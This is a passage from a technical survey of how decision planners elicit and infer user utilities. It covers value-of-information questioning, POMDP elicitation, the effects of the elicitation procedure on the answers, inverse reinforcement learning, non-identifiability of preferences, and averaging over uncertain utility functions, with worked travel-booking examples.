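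Most of the prior's value came from the model's knowledge of the task. Leaving out all facts about the user made little difference to how much the prior improved log-loss on five of the seven datasets. On four datasets, accuracy was even slightly higher without the facts. For American car buyers, for example, it was 56.5% without them and 52.3% with them. London travel was the clearest exception, where adding the facts raised accuracy from 46.8% to 61.9%. Those facts included whether the person had a driving licence and whether the household owned a car, which are good predictors of whether someone will drive.

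The language model underestimated its own uncertainty. The researchers asked it for a plausible range for each trade-off, then had to widen those ranges about sixteenfold before the system learned properly from new choices. They eventually set the spread themselves. An overconfident prior would lead a planner that decides what to ask to conclude that it had nothing left to learn.

All the language models in these tests were small by current standards, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. The advantage also fades quickly. On three datasets, the zero-centred prior was just as accurate after a single observed choice. A simpler method is to give the same language model the user's past choices and have it predict the next one directly. This was never significantly more accurate than using the prior and its updating rule, and was up to 18 points less accurate.

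### Choosing the next question

Once it has a prior, the planner can work out whether a question is worth asking. The planner that Chajewska and colleagues described in 2000 repeats four steps:

1. Find the plan with the highest expected utility under the current distribution.
2. Estimate how much utility the user would lose on average if the planner stopped here. If the expected loss is below a set threshold, recommend the plan and stop.
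3. Otherwise, find the most valuable question and ask it.
4. Update the distribution with the answer and return to the first step.

In the second step, the planner draws many utility functions from its distribution. It finds the best plan for each, calculates the loss from using the current recommendation instead, and averages the losses.

In the third step, the planner values a question by its *expected value of information*. It works out which plan it would choose after each possible answer and the expected utility of that plan. It then averages these utilities, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the expected utility of its current plan.

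Suppose the traveller's flight leaves with probability 0.8, and the planner considers every value of the train's utility *u* between 0 and 1 equally likely. The train plan then has an expected utility of 0.5 and the flight plan 0.8, so the planner would book the flight. This is a mistake only if *u* is above 0.8, which has a probability of 0.2, and the average loss in that case is 0.1. The expected loss is therefore 0.02. A planner with a threshold of 0.03 would book the flight without asking anything, while one with a threshold of 0.01 would look for a question to ask.

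Suppose it asks whether *u* is above 0.8. If she says yes, *u* averages 0.9 and it books the train. If she says no, it books the flight as before:

0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.82

The question is worth 0.02. Now suppose the planner asks whether *u* is above 0.6. A "yes" has probability 0.4 and raises the average to 0.8, which makes the train only as good as the flight. After a "no", the flight is clearly better. The expected utility is 0.80 whether or not the planner asks, so the question is worth nothing. The planner would learn more about her feelings from this question than from the other one, since it divides the range more evenly, but neither answer would give the planner a reason to change the ticket.

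For any threshold *t* between 0.6 and 1, the gain is (1 − t)(t − 0.6)/2. It is zero at both ends and peaks at 0.02 when *t* is 0.8, where the two plans are equally good. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best threshold always lies at such a point. A threshold of 0.8 separates a traveller at 0.75, who should fly, from one at 0.9, who should take the train, whereas both could answer "yes" if the planner asked about 0.7.

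With only two plans and one unknown utility, the best question amounts to asking the person which plan they prefer. The method becomes useful when there are many outcomes. If the planner holds the other utilities at their averages, each plan's expected utility is a straight line in the one utility it might ask about. The planner then only has to check the values where two of these lines cross, and for each outcome the number of values to check grows no faster than the size of the decision tree. This is an approximation when the utilities are correlated, but the test for when to stop asking still uses the full distribution.

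This planner may ask about miscarriage once and then move to something else, unlike the interviewer in an ordinary standard gamble, because a second question might not affect the choice of test. Its questions also tend to be easier, since people answer most reliably when the probability in the question is far from their indifference point. Over twenty questions, the average distance was 0.21.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on 51 women's recorded utility functions, using a decision model with all 108 outcomes. They learned the prior from four-fifths of the women and tried it on the rest, then repeated this until every woman had been in the test group. They also repeated the test for different maternal ages, on the assumption that age did not affect the utilities. The ranges below show how the averages varied with age:

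| | Looser stopping threshold | Threshold of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average utility lost | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility lost | 0.28 | 0.087 |

Nine questions is a realistic number for a clinic. At the looser threshold, the planner asked far fewer questions than the earlier clustering method and had a comparable average loss. At a threshold of 0.02, its average loss was substantially lower than that of the earlier method. The planner usually overestimated how much utility a woman stood to lose, so it tended to ask too many questions.

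Although the average loss under this rule looks harmless, someone lost 0.28, more than a quarter of the whole scale. The stopping test limits the average loss across everyone the planner still considers possible, so it can accept a bad result for an unlikely kind of person. A designer who cares more about the worst case can choose questions that reduce the largest possible regret. Wang and Boutilier take this approach in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*.

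The experiment was also easier for the planner than real use in a clinic would be. The answers came from recorded utility functions, so no simulated woman misunderstood a question or changed her mind. The prior treated the utilities of different outcomes as unrelated, because 51 women were too few to learn the correlations reliably.

### Planning several questions ahead

The loop values each question as though it were the last. Boutilier gives an example in which this stops the planner from asking anything, even though a few questions would help a great deal.

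We can picture his seven outcomes as towns, six of which form a ring around a lake. The planner knows that the user would love two neighbouring lake towns, with utilities of about 0.95, and dislike the other four, with utilities of about 0.05, but it has no idea which two she would love. She can choose from six lake tickets, each of which takes her to one of two neighbouring towns with equal probability. A seventh ticket takes her to an inland town that she values at about 0.75.

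Before the planner asks any questions, each lake town has a one-in-three chance of being one she loves, so its average utility is 0.35. Every lake ticket is therefore worth 0.35, and the planner prefers the inland town.

Suppose it asks whether she would love town 2, and she says yes. The other town she loves must be 1 or 3. The ticket for towns 1 and 2 now offers an even chance of a utility of 0.95 or one that averages 0.5:

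0.5 · 0.95 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.725

This is still below 0.75. If she says no, the best lake ticket is worth 0.5. The planner would choose the inland town after either answer, so the question has no value by itself. The same is true of every other single question, so a one-step planner books the inland town without asking any.

A second question would have made the first one worthwhile. After a "yes" about town 2, asking about town 3 identifies the pair, and the right ticket is worth 0.95. After a "no", two more questions are enough. The planner needs about 2.7 questions on average, and Boutilier subtracts 0.02 for each. If the person answers correctly, the expected result is therefore about 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the safe choice.

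To find such sequences, Boutilier treats elicitation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which is a standard model for choosing a series of actions when something important is hidden. Here the hidden thing is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout. The planner can ask a question, which costs something and brings an answer, or make its final decision, which ends the process. Let *P* be its current distribution over utility functions and *P_r* the distribution after answer *r*. Leaving out a discount for delay, the value of being in position *P* is the larger of two quantities:

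- the expected utility of the best plan now
- the value of the best question, which is −c(q) + Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) · V(P_r)

The cost *c(q)* covers the user's time and effort, measured on the same scale as her utilities. The value *V(P_r)* includes anything the planner could gain from further questions. A one-step method uses only the expected utility of the best plan at that point, so it misses the pair of towns.

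Looking two questions ahead would get the planner started in this example, and Boutilier notes that the one-step method can easily be extended to look further. But a planner that looks only two questions ahead could fail when the chain of clues is longer.

The formulation also allows for wrong answers, by giving each type of question a fixed chance of error. Errors can change what is worth asking. Suppose the traveller is equally likely to have any utility for the train, but now has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, whatever her utility. The planner again asks whether *u* is above 0.8. It hears "yes" with probability 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.26, and nearly a third of those answers are mistakes. After a "yes", the average of *u* is:

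(0.18 · 0.9 + 0.08 · 0.4) / 0.26 ≈ 0.75

This is below 0.8, so the planner still books the flight, and a question that was worth 0.02 is now worth nothing. If it asks again after a "yes" and gets another "yes", the average rises to about 0.88 and it books the train. Asking up to twice is worth about 0.013, even though asking once gains nothing. The planner should therefore use this plan if each question lowers her utility by less than about 0.01.

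The second answer helps only if its errors are independent of the first answer's errors. A traveller who misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again, so rewording it would be better. A fixed error rate is also a rough assumption, because people make most of their mistakes near the indifference point, where they lose little utility by being wrong. If a traveller's true value is 0.81 and she says it is below 0.8, she loses only 0.01.

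The planner can't compute the exact solution because the possible utility functions and the possible questions are both continuous. Boutilier therefore approximated the value of each question in advance. On a problem with four outcomes, this took a little over three hours, after which the planner could pick a question in a few hundredths of a second. The approximations were crude, and he reports that the procedure frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. In a problem with seven outcomes, it sometimes kept asking questions when it already had enough information to decide. The argument for looking ahead is sound, but these experiments don't show that this program would have asked real people better questions than the simpler loop.

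### When the answer depends on the question

So far, an error has meant a difference between what the user says and her actual utility. Some psychological evidence suggests that she may not have a utility until somebody asks her about it.

Lenert, Cher and colleagues (1998), in *The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations*, measured how healthy, paid volunteers valued living with the effects of Gaucher's disease, an inherited disorder. They randomly assigned the volunteers to two computer programs that described the illness in the same way and differed only in how they searched for a volunteer's utility. One used titration, which changes the probability in small steps until the volunteer's answer changes, and the other used ping-pong, which alternates between high and low probabilities.

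The search procedure strongly influenced the results, and together with the type of scale it changed the average utility of the same state of health by up to 0.28. Lenert and colleagues repeated the measurements in the second and third weeks and found that the differences persisted, with no sign that the answers were converging. They concluded that eliciting utilities heavily influences them and may even create them.

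Other comparisons also found that utilities depend on how they are elicited. *Utility Elicitation Using Single-Item Questions Compared with a Computerized Interview* (2001) found an average utility of 0.90 when people answered a single question and 0.80 when a computer led the same people through a longer search. The correlation between the two measurements was only 0.54. Chajewska and Koller had two sets of answers from the 51 women in their study, one from standard gambles and one from marks on a visual scale. They analysed the sets separately because the two methods are known to give very different utilities, and the best structures they found for the two sets also differed.

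This problem affects the priors as well as the questions. A planner that learns its prior from titration interviews and then asks questions in another order may combine numbers that don't belong on the same scale. Stalmeier, Goldstein and colleagues found in *What Should Be Reported in a Methods Section on Utility Assessment?* that published studies often did not explain how they had measured utilities. They listed the details that studies should report, which a designer needs when using someone else's database. The adaptive loop is also a search procedure, so its choice of questions may influence the answers.

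One reply is that the planner can make a decision without the exact number. If one procedure gives the train a utility of 0.3 and another gives it 0.58, the planner chooses the flight either way. Chajewska and colleagues' questions tend to be far from the indifference point, so a modest shift wouldn't change a yes into a no. But their average distance of 0.21 is smaller than the largest difference Lenert and colleagues found, so some answers probably would change.

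The planner also can't treat the effect as random noise, which tends to cancel out over repeated questions, because a procedure that raises the answer this week will probably raise it next week too. Boutilier's error rates could include a known bias, but someone would have to say which procedure is unbiased, and there may be no correct answer.

People may also give unstable answers because they have never experienced what they are asked to value. Hui and Boutilier (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, let some people try the options before answering. They studied a toolbar that suggests ways to highlight text on a slide, with outcomes that differed in how much help the user needed, how long the toolbar was and how good its suggestions were. Thirteen people answered standard gamble questions about imagined toolbars. Another eight did 20 small highlighting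 tasks for every question, ten with one fixed toolbar and ten with a mixture of the best and worst toolbars. If the gamble gave a 70% chance of the best toolbar, they saw it in seven of the ten mixed tasks.

The two groups' average utilities differed significantly overall, but for only one of the 18 outcomes individually. People who had used the toolbars tended to value most outcomes more highly. Trying everything took two hours, compared with half an hour for imagining it, and the participants got tired.

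Two shorter versions were also tested. In the first, a brief training session followed by imagined questions produced lower values than imagination alone, perhaps because people quickly noticed the effort of reading the toolbar but hadn't used it long enough to appreciate the benefit. The second added five hands-on questions, took an hour, and produced answers close to those of the full version. The first result suggests that a little experience may be worse than none, but the groups of eight or nine people were too small to settle this.

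Hui and Boutilier believe that the hands-on answers are closer to people's true preferences, but acknowledge that their experiment can't prove it. Their reason is stronger than a mere difference in the numbers, since someone who has used a toolbar knows something relevant that someone who has only seen a picture of it doesn't. The same method can't be used for many important decisions. For example, a patient choosing a prenatal test can't first experience a miscarriage to find out how bad it would be. Chajewska and Koller also note that people who have lived through an outcome tend to give it a higher utility than those who only imagine it, so the planner might have to decide whether to use the person's current utilities or the ones they will have when living with the result.

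The planner can still use unstable answers if it finds out how unstable they are. It can ask about the same outcome in two different ways and compare the results. Suppose one method gives the train a utility of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.88. If the flight has a 0.95 chance of leaving, the planner should book the flight under either figure. If the chance is 0.8, it should book the flight under the first figure and the train under the second, and averaging the two to 0.74 would hide the disagreement. The planner can treat the range from 0.6 to 0.88 as it would treat incomplete preferences, by showing her both tickets and the risk of being stranded and letting her choose.

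## Inferring utilities from observed choices

A planner can also infer its user's utilities from her past choices. A booking service, for example, often has a record of her past tickets before it asks her anything, and using the record takes none of her time. The planner assumes a rule for how utilities lead to choices, then works out which utilities would make the recorded choices likely.

The simplest rule is that she always takes the plan with the highest expected utility. If the flight has a 0.8 chance of leaving and she takes the train, her utility for the train, *u*, must be at least 0.8. If she flies on another day, when the chance is 0.9, *u* is at most 0.9. Each choice rules out some values of *u*, as an answer to a standard gamble would.

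People sometimes book the wrong ticket, so a more forgiving rule makes the better plan only more likely:

P(train) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · [EU(train plan) − EU(flight plan)]))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected utilities as the scores and an added *sharpness* parameter, *k*. When *k* is 0, she chooses at random, and as *k* rises, she comes closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility.

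Suppose *k* is 10, the flight's chance is 0.8, and the planner considers *u* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.9 equally likely. A traveller with *u* = 0.9 takes the train with probability 0.73, and one with *u* = 0.7 does so with probability 0.27. When the planner sees her take the train, its probability that *u* = 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Two more train journeys under the same conditions would raise it to 0.95. Under the perfect-maximizer rule, the first journey would have raised it to 1.

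Some choices reveal much less. If the flight had only a 0.3 chance of leaving, both travellers would almost always take the train, and seeing her do so would barely change the planner's estimate. If the flight were certain to leave, a perfect maximizer would take it whatever her *u*. *Uncertain decisions facilitate better preference learning* finds that decisions under uncertainty make preferences easier to identify. In one of its examples, the decision whether to convict someone whose guilt is in doubt reveals how the decision-maker weighs convicting the innocent against letting criminals go free.

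The planner rarely knows how reliably its user chooses what they prefer. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) put a prior on both this reliability and the user's preferences, and estimate both from behaviour. In their simulations, plans based on the inferred preferences served the observed agent better than its own behaviour did, which is possible because a planner that treats some choices as mistakes can avoid repeating them.

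### Constraints from a decision tree

*Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit, 2001) assumes that the person maximizes expected utility throughout a decision tree, in which early choices lead to later ones. Each choice the planner observes must then have at least as much expected utility for her as every alternative at that point. The planner knows the probabilities, so each comparison gives an inequality in the unknown utilities. Her utility function lies in the region where all the inequalities hold.

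Suppose a cancelled flight now leaves the traveller with a choice between a night bus, with utility *b*, and a hotel, with utility *h*. She goes to the airport, the airline cancels the flight, and she takes the bus. Her two decisions give two constraints:

b ≥ h

0.8 + 0.2b ≥ u

If the flight leaves as planned, the planner never observes what she would have done after a cancellation, so it can infer only that 0.8 plus 0.2 times the larger of *b* and *h* is at least *u*.

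*Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005) compared two ways of handling decisions that were not observed. An earlier program relaxed the constraints to allow for anything the person might have done. The new programs estimate the missing decisions from those already observed, which keeps the constraints tight but can make them false. In the experiments, estimating the missing decisions gave more accurate results and needed fewer observations.

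Strict constraints also fail when choices conflict, for example if the traveller takes the train when the flight's chance is 0.8 but flies when it is 0.7. Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, treat such choices as random deviations from an underlying true utility function. Her *u* might be 0.75 in general, but a little above 0.8 on the first day and a little below 0.7 on the second. The logistic rule also gives 0.75 as the best estimate, but it attributes the conflict to mistakes in choosing rather than to shifting utilities.

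Nielsen and Jensen offer one algorithm that processes all the choices together and another that adapts as choices arrive. The second is better for a user whose tastes are changing, because her older choices are out of date and shouldn't count as errors.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Many actions matter only because of what they lead to. A driver who leaves the motorway at junction 9, for example, is usually going somewhere beyond it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from sequences of such actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the task in 2000. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes it as the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, because the system receives the behaviour and looks for the reward.

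To test a candidate reward function, the planner calculates *Q(s, a)*, the expected total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. It then needs a choice rule, such as:

P(a in s) = exp(k · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(k · Q(s, a′))

The sum is over all actions available in that state. Multiplying these probabilities across every step gives the likelihood of the driver's whole route.

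Suppose she can choose a toll road, which takes 40 minutes and costs £5, or a free coast road, which takes 60 minutes. The planner assumes that each minute of driving reduces her reward by 1 unit and each pound she spends reduces it by *w*. If she always maximizes her reward and takes the coast road, then 60 must be at most 40 + 5*w*, so a pound is worth at least four minutes to her. The planner can now predict that she would refuse to pay £3 to save ten minutes on a road she has never driven, where a system that only copied her turns would have no examples to follow.

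Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. One of their methods, as described by Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, looks for the reward function with the largest gap between the best action and the second best. This method needs a good estimate of what the person would do even in states she seldom visits. In some environments there is no gap to maximize, because every action ties with another.

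### Learning a person's attitude to risk

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people maximize their expected total reward and so are neutral about risk. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) instead assumes that a person maximizes the expected value of *U*(total reward). The reward function describes her task, and the utility function *U* describes her attitude to risk. She is neutral about risk if *U* is a straight line, avoids risk if *U* flattens as total reward increases, and seeks risk if *U* steepens.

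In their main example, a person chooses between a safe €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the safe money if they have earned nothing so far, but to gamble if they already have €1,000. We can reproduce this by supposing that the gamble pays half the time and that *U* is the square root:

| Money so far | Safe €50 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | √50 ≈ 7.07 | ½√150 + ½√0 ≈ 6.12 |
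| €1,000 | √1,050 ≈ 32.40 | ½√1,150 + ½√1,000 ≈ 32.77 |

The offer is the same in both rows, so a rule based only on the current offer can't explain why her choice changes. A designer could add the money earned so far to the state, as with the parked car, but the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli keep that number manageable by rounding.

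Their method assumes that the planner already knows the reward function and has to learn only *U*. Even then, behaviour in a single environment is not enough to identify *U*. If *U*(0) is 0, taking the safe €50 with an empty wallet shows only that *U*(50) is at least half of *U*(150), which is true of many curves. They prove that two utility functions can fit the same behaviour perfectly but share no optimal policy once the probabilities or rewards change. If the environment involves no chance, behaviour gives no information about *U*, because every increasing function ranks guaranteed totals in the same order.

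They also prove that *U* becomes unique if the planner knows every optimal policy for every possible set of probabilities and rewards, given at least three states, two actions and two steps. This is enough because these environments include standard gambles at every probability, and the probability at which the person's choice switches gives the utility of each total. A real record of behaviour covers only a few environments, so the planner will usually have a range of possible curves.

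For a candidate *U*, the two algorithms calculate how much expected utility the observed behaviour loses in each environment compared with the best behaviour under *U*, and add up these losses. One classifies a given candidate by whether its total loss is below a threshold, and the other searches for a candidate with a small total loss.

The researchers asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step problem with money, given different amounts already earned. Ten of the 15 made choices that depended on the amount. This supports a model in which past earnings matter, but the count alone doesn't show that expected utility explains the pattern, since careless answers could also vary with the amount. The search worked best on these answers with very large steps, which the researchers attribute partly to the many utility functions that fit a single environment.

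### When many reward functions fit

A reward function that gives every state a reward of 0 fits any behaviour, because all plans are then equally good and whatever the person does is optimal. Ng and Russell's method excludes this explanation when another reward function produces a gap between the best action and the second best. The logistic rule excludes it because, under that rule, someone with no preference would choose each of two tickets half the time. Choosing the train twenty times in a row would then have a probability of about one in a million.

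Less trivial explanations also fit the driver's choice. She may have taken the coast road to avoid the toll, or she may care little about the toll and like the sea. The planner can't tell which until she has to choose between the toll road and a free inland road.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reports a distinction by Amin and Singh. Some reward functions differ only in their zero point and unit, which makes no difference to the best behaviour. Others would lead to different best behaviour in other environments, and the planner can tell these apart by observing optimal behaviour in enough environments.

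More environments can also help when choices are noisy. Suppose the traveller takes the train 73% of the time when the flight has a 0.8 chance of leaving. This fits *u* = 0.9 with a sharpness of 10, but also *u* = 0.85 with a sharpness of 20. If the flight's chance rises to 0.9, she would take the train 50% of the time under the first combination and 27% under the second, so a few dozen journeys would probably be enough to tell them apart. The method assumes that the logistic rule is roughly right and that the sharpness is the same in both conditions.

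### Goals and errors of reasoning

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a planner can infer if it doesn't know how its user reasons. They represent the user by two unknowns, a reward function and a decision procedure that turns any reward function into behaviour. The procedure includes all her biases and mistakes. The planner observes only her behaviour and must infer both unknowns from it.

This is impossible without further assumptions, because any reward function fits any behaviour if the decision procedure is strange enough. To remove every other difficulty, suppose the planner knows exactly what the traveller would do in every situation. She takes the train whenever the flight's chance of leaving is below 0.9, and otherwise flies. Here are five explanations, following their construction:

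| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| The flight most, being stranded least, and the train at 0.9 | She maximizes expected utility |
| Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 to her | She follows this pattern whatever she wants |
| To follow this pattern for its own sake | She takes the action she values most |
| To avoid following this pattern | She takes the action she values least |
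| Being stranded most and the flight least | She minimizes expected utility |

All five produce the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer can't show which is correct. A planner that acted on the last one would try to strand her.

The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the reward function and the decision procedure. Running the procedure on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three explanations in the middle of the table come close to this minimum, since each needs only the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. The last explanation adds only two minus signs to the first, one for the utilities and one for the procedure.

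They also conjecture that the true explanation of a real person is considerably more complex than the minimum, because it has to specify the strength of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate or for wine. They support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and change their minds about it. The reversed explanation seems more troubling to me, because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Whatever the true explanation is, its reversal fits equally well and is about as simple, at least in any programming language where a minus sign adds little to the length of a program.

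The potential loss is large. Suppose a planner must choose one of two tickets. One is worth 1 to the user and the other −1, but the planner doesn't know which is which. Either ticket could leave her 2 worse off than the better choice, and tossing a coin would still leave her 1 worse off on average. No policy can guarantee a regret of less than half the worst possible, according to a general result by Everitt and colleagues that Armstrong and Mindermann apply here.

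The problem can arise without such peculiar decision procedures. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens. That is unlikely given the cards, but it would explain why he is playing so confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe, based on the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the four tens. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two goals are exact opposites here.

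People make this kind of judgement about each other all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. They argue that a machine needs some of these assumptions too, because it can't learn them from behaviour alone.

### Ways to narrow the explanations

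Some assumptions come from what psychologists know about human error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2016) builds false beliefs and inconsistency over time into the model of how a person plans. Suppose a strike has reduced the flight's chance of leaving to 0.5, but the traveller hasn't heard about it and books the flight believing the chance is 0.95. A planner that assumes she knows about the strike will infer that her *u* is at most 0.5, when her choice, given what she believed, implies only that it is at most 0.95.

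Evans and colleagues also showed people the choices they gave their model. Like the model, the people explained some choices by systematic errors and seemed to allow for these when they inferred preferences. This gives an example of a workable assumption, which is a list of likely errors. The theorem still holds, since the list comes from outside the observed behaviour. The list has to stay fairly short, because if the planner allows any false belief, it can infer almost nothing about *u* from one flight booking.

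The planner can also check whether the preferences it infers in one setting predict choices in another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this with language models as the subjects. They fitted preferences together with several kinds of imperfection, including short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the previous action, and occasional random choices. Choice models fitted to one game could still partly predict choices in two others. This is good evidence against explanations that fit only one game. It can't rule out that the chooser's goals and reasoning are both fully reversed, because that explanation makes identical predictions in every game. The planner therefore still has to assume that choosers tend to choose what they value.

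The planner can also learn from answers to questions. When it saw the traveller take the train, its probability for *u* = 0.9 rose to 0.73. Suppose it then asks whether her *u* is above 0.8, and her answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors in her answer and her choice are independent, a yes raises the probability to 0.96 and a no lowers it to 0.23. A no would conflict with her choice, which would be a reason to ask what happened that day, since she may have taken the train to travel with a colleague.

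A user's answer is also behaviour, so a sufficiently perverse decision procedure could make her say the opposite of what she wants. The planner must therefore assume that she is trying to answer truthfully, which is a much milder assumption than perfect rationality and surely right for most users. But stated and revealed preferences may still differ. Abels and colleagues found that the preferences language models expressed in standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played games, although this may not hold for people.

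A person can also judge behaviour that she couldn't demonstrate herself. For example, a passenger who can't drive could still say which of two journeys was more comfortable. Freire da Silva, Costa and Lima (2006) describe a version of inverse reinforcement learning in which an evaluator compares behaviours and the system learns the reward from those comparisons.

### Choosers who don't notice everything

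The logistic rule treats a nearly even split between two options as a sign that they are almost equally good. The difference may also be large but hard to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates these cases by describing the log-odds of choosing one option over another, ln(P / (1 − P)), as:

log-odds = default + attention · difference in value

The default covers habit, option order and anything else that favours one option regardless of its value. Attention, which is never negative, measures how strongly the difference in value affects this choice.

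Suppose the traveller takes the train instead of the flight 73% of the time, so the log-odds are 1. Any of these accounts fits:

- The train plan is better by 0.1, her attention is 10, and she has no habit.
- The two plans are equally good, and a habit of taking the train adds 1.
- The flight plan is better by 0.1, her attention is 10, and her habit adds 2.

Xing proves that the same can happen for any set of options. For any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, so neither more data of the same kind nor a more flexible statistical model helps. The result resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's, but the errors it assumes are ordinary. But if the planner can rule out habit and other defaults, the more frequent choice must be the better one, and only the size of the difference remains unknown.

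Scores fitted to all the choices together can get the order wrong even when the majority chooses the better option in every pair. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose they are tickets, and the advantage of B over C is printed in bold while A's advantages are in the small print. In one version of the example, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank B above A because B's large margin over C raises its score.

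One test for this kind of mismatch is to add up the log-odds around a cycle, since the total would be zero if each option had a single score. Here the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A, which add up to 2. Xing applied this test to 15,001 votes between pairs of 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, while random error alone would produce 2.5% on average and reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The excess is small, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. Xing acknowledges that it could also reflect disagreement between voters, since the votes come from many people and many prompts.

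Knowing how a person reached her choice might help to separate attention from value. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference in closeness. Responses took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time for a single choice gave a little information about the size of the difference, whereas the choice itself gave almost none. The effect of the same difference on choices also varied sixfold between people.

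A booking service could record how long a user hesitates, but her hesitation would be harder to interpret than in a task like judging angles, where the information needed for the right answer is visible. A traveller who never opens the small print may choose quickly, and the planner could mistake this for a strong preference. The planner would learn more by showing the cancellation terms next to the price and seeing whether she still chooses the same ticket.

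## Choosing a plan when the utilities are uncertain

The user's answers and past choices are usually consistent with many utility functions. The planner may have a probability for each function, or only a set of functions it can't rule out. It still has to choose a plan, such as which ticket to book, and the right way to choose depends on which kind of knowledge it has.

### Averaging over the possible functions

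Suppose the planner gives each possible utility function *u* a probability P(*u*). A plan has a different expected utility under each function, and the planner can average these figures using the probabilities as weights. The result is the plan's *expected expected utility*, an average over both outcomes and utility functions:

EEU(d) = Σ_u P(u) · Σ_s Pr_d(s) · u(s)

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the planner can average each outcome's utility first:

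EEU(d) = Σ_s Pr_d(s) · ū(s), where ū(s) = Σ_u P(u) · u(s)

The second line is the plan's ordinary expected utility under the mean utilities ū. The plan that is best on average is therefore the one that would be best for a user whose utilities were exactly ū. This is why the planner could earlier use 0.7 for a train equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 0.9.

The plan with the highest mean utility may not be the best under any single utility function. Suppose a user loves either beaches or mountains, with equal probability. A beach holiday is worth 1 to her if she loves beaches and 0 otherwise, a mountain holiday is worth 1 if she loves mountains and 0 otherwise, and a lake holiday is worth 0.6 either way. The mean utilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so the planner books the lake.

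The derivation assumes that a plan's probabilities are the same whichever utility function is true. This assumption fails if the user will later act on her own preferences. Suppose the traveller can exchange her train ticket for the flight, which leaves with probability 0.8. If the train is worth 0.5 to her, she exchanges the ticket and gets an expected utility of 0.8. If the train is worth 0.9, she keeps the ticket. The exchangeable ticket is worth 0.85 on average. A planner that used the train's average utility of 0.7 would predict that she always exchanges the ticket, and would value it at only 0.8.

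### When the average depends on the scale

*On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) points out that decisions made this way are sensitive to how the planner represents each utility function. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by 10 doesn't change her preferences. But if the planner multiplies only one of the possible functions by 10, that function has ten times as much influence on the average. Adding a constant to one function doesn't affect the decision, because it changes every plan's average by the same amount.

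Suppose there are three outcomes and two hypotheses about the user:

| | Probability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Each available plan leads with certainty to either A or B. A has a mean utility of 0.45 and B has a mean utility of 0.55 · 0.6 = 0.33, so the planner chooses A.

No plan can reach C, so a designer might reasonably remove it and rescale each function to run from 0 to 1 again. Hypothesis 1 still gives A and B utilities of 1 and 0, but Hypothesis 2 now gives them 0 and 1. The averages become 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, so the planner switches to B, even though the plans, the user's possible preferences and the planner's beliefs about them haven't changed.

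The planner's choice depends on whether the user would prefer A under the first hypothesis more strongly than she would prefer B under the second. The planner can't learn this from her choices, because she has only one of the two sets of preferences. Comparing the utilities of two people poses the same difficulty.

Chajewska and colleagues note that utility functions must share a zero point and a scale to be comparable, and assume that the functions in their database already do. But there are several ways to put functions on a common scale, and *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses two. One makes the attribute weights add up to 1, and the other makes their squares add up to 1. Both represent the same preferences, so either can describe one user, but they can give different averages across users.

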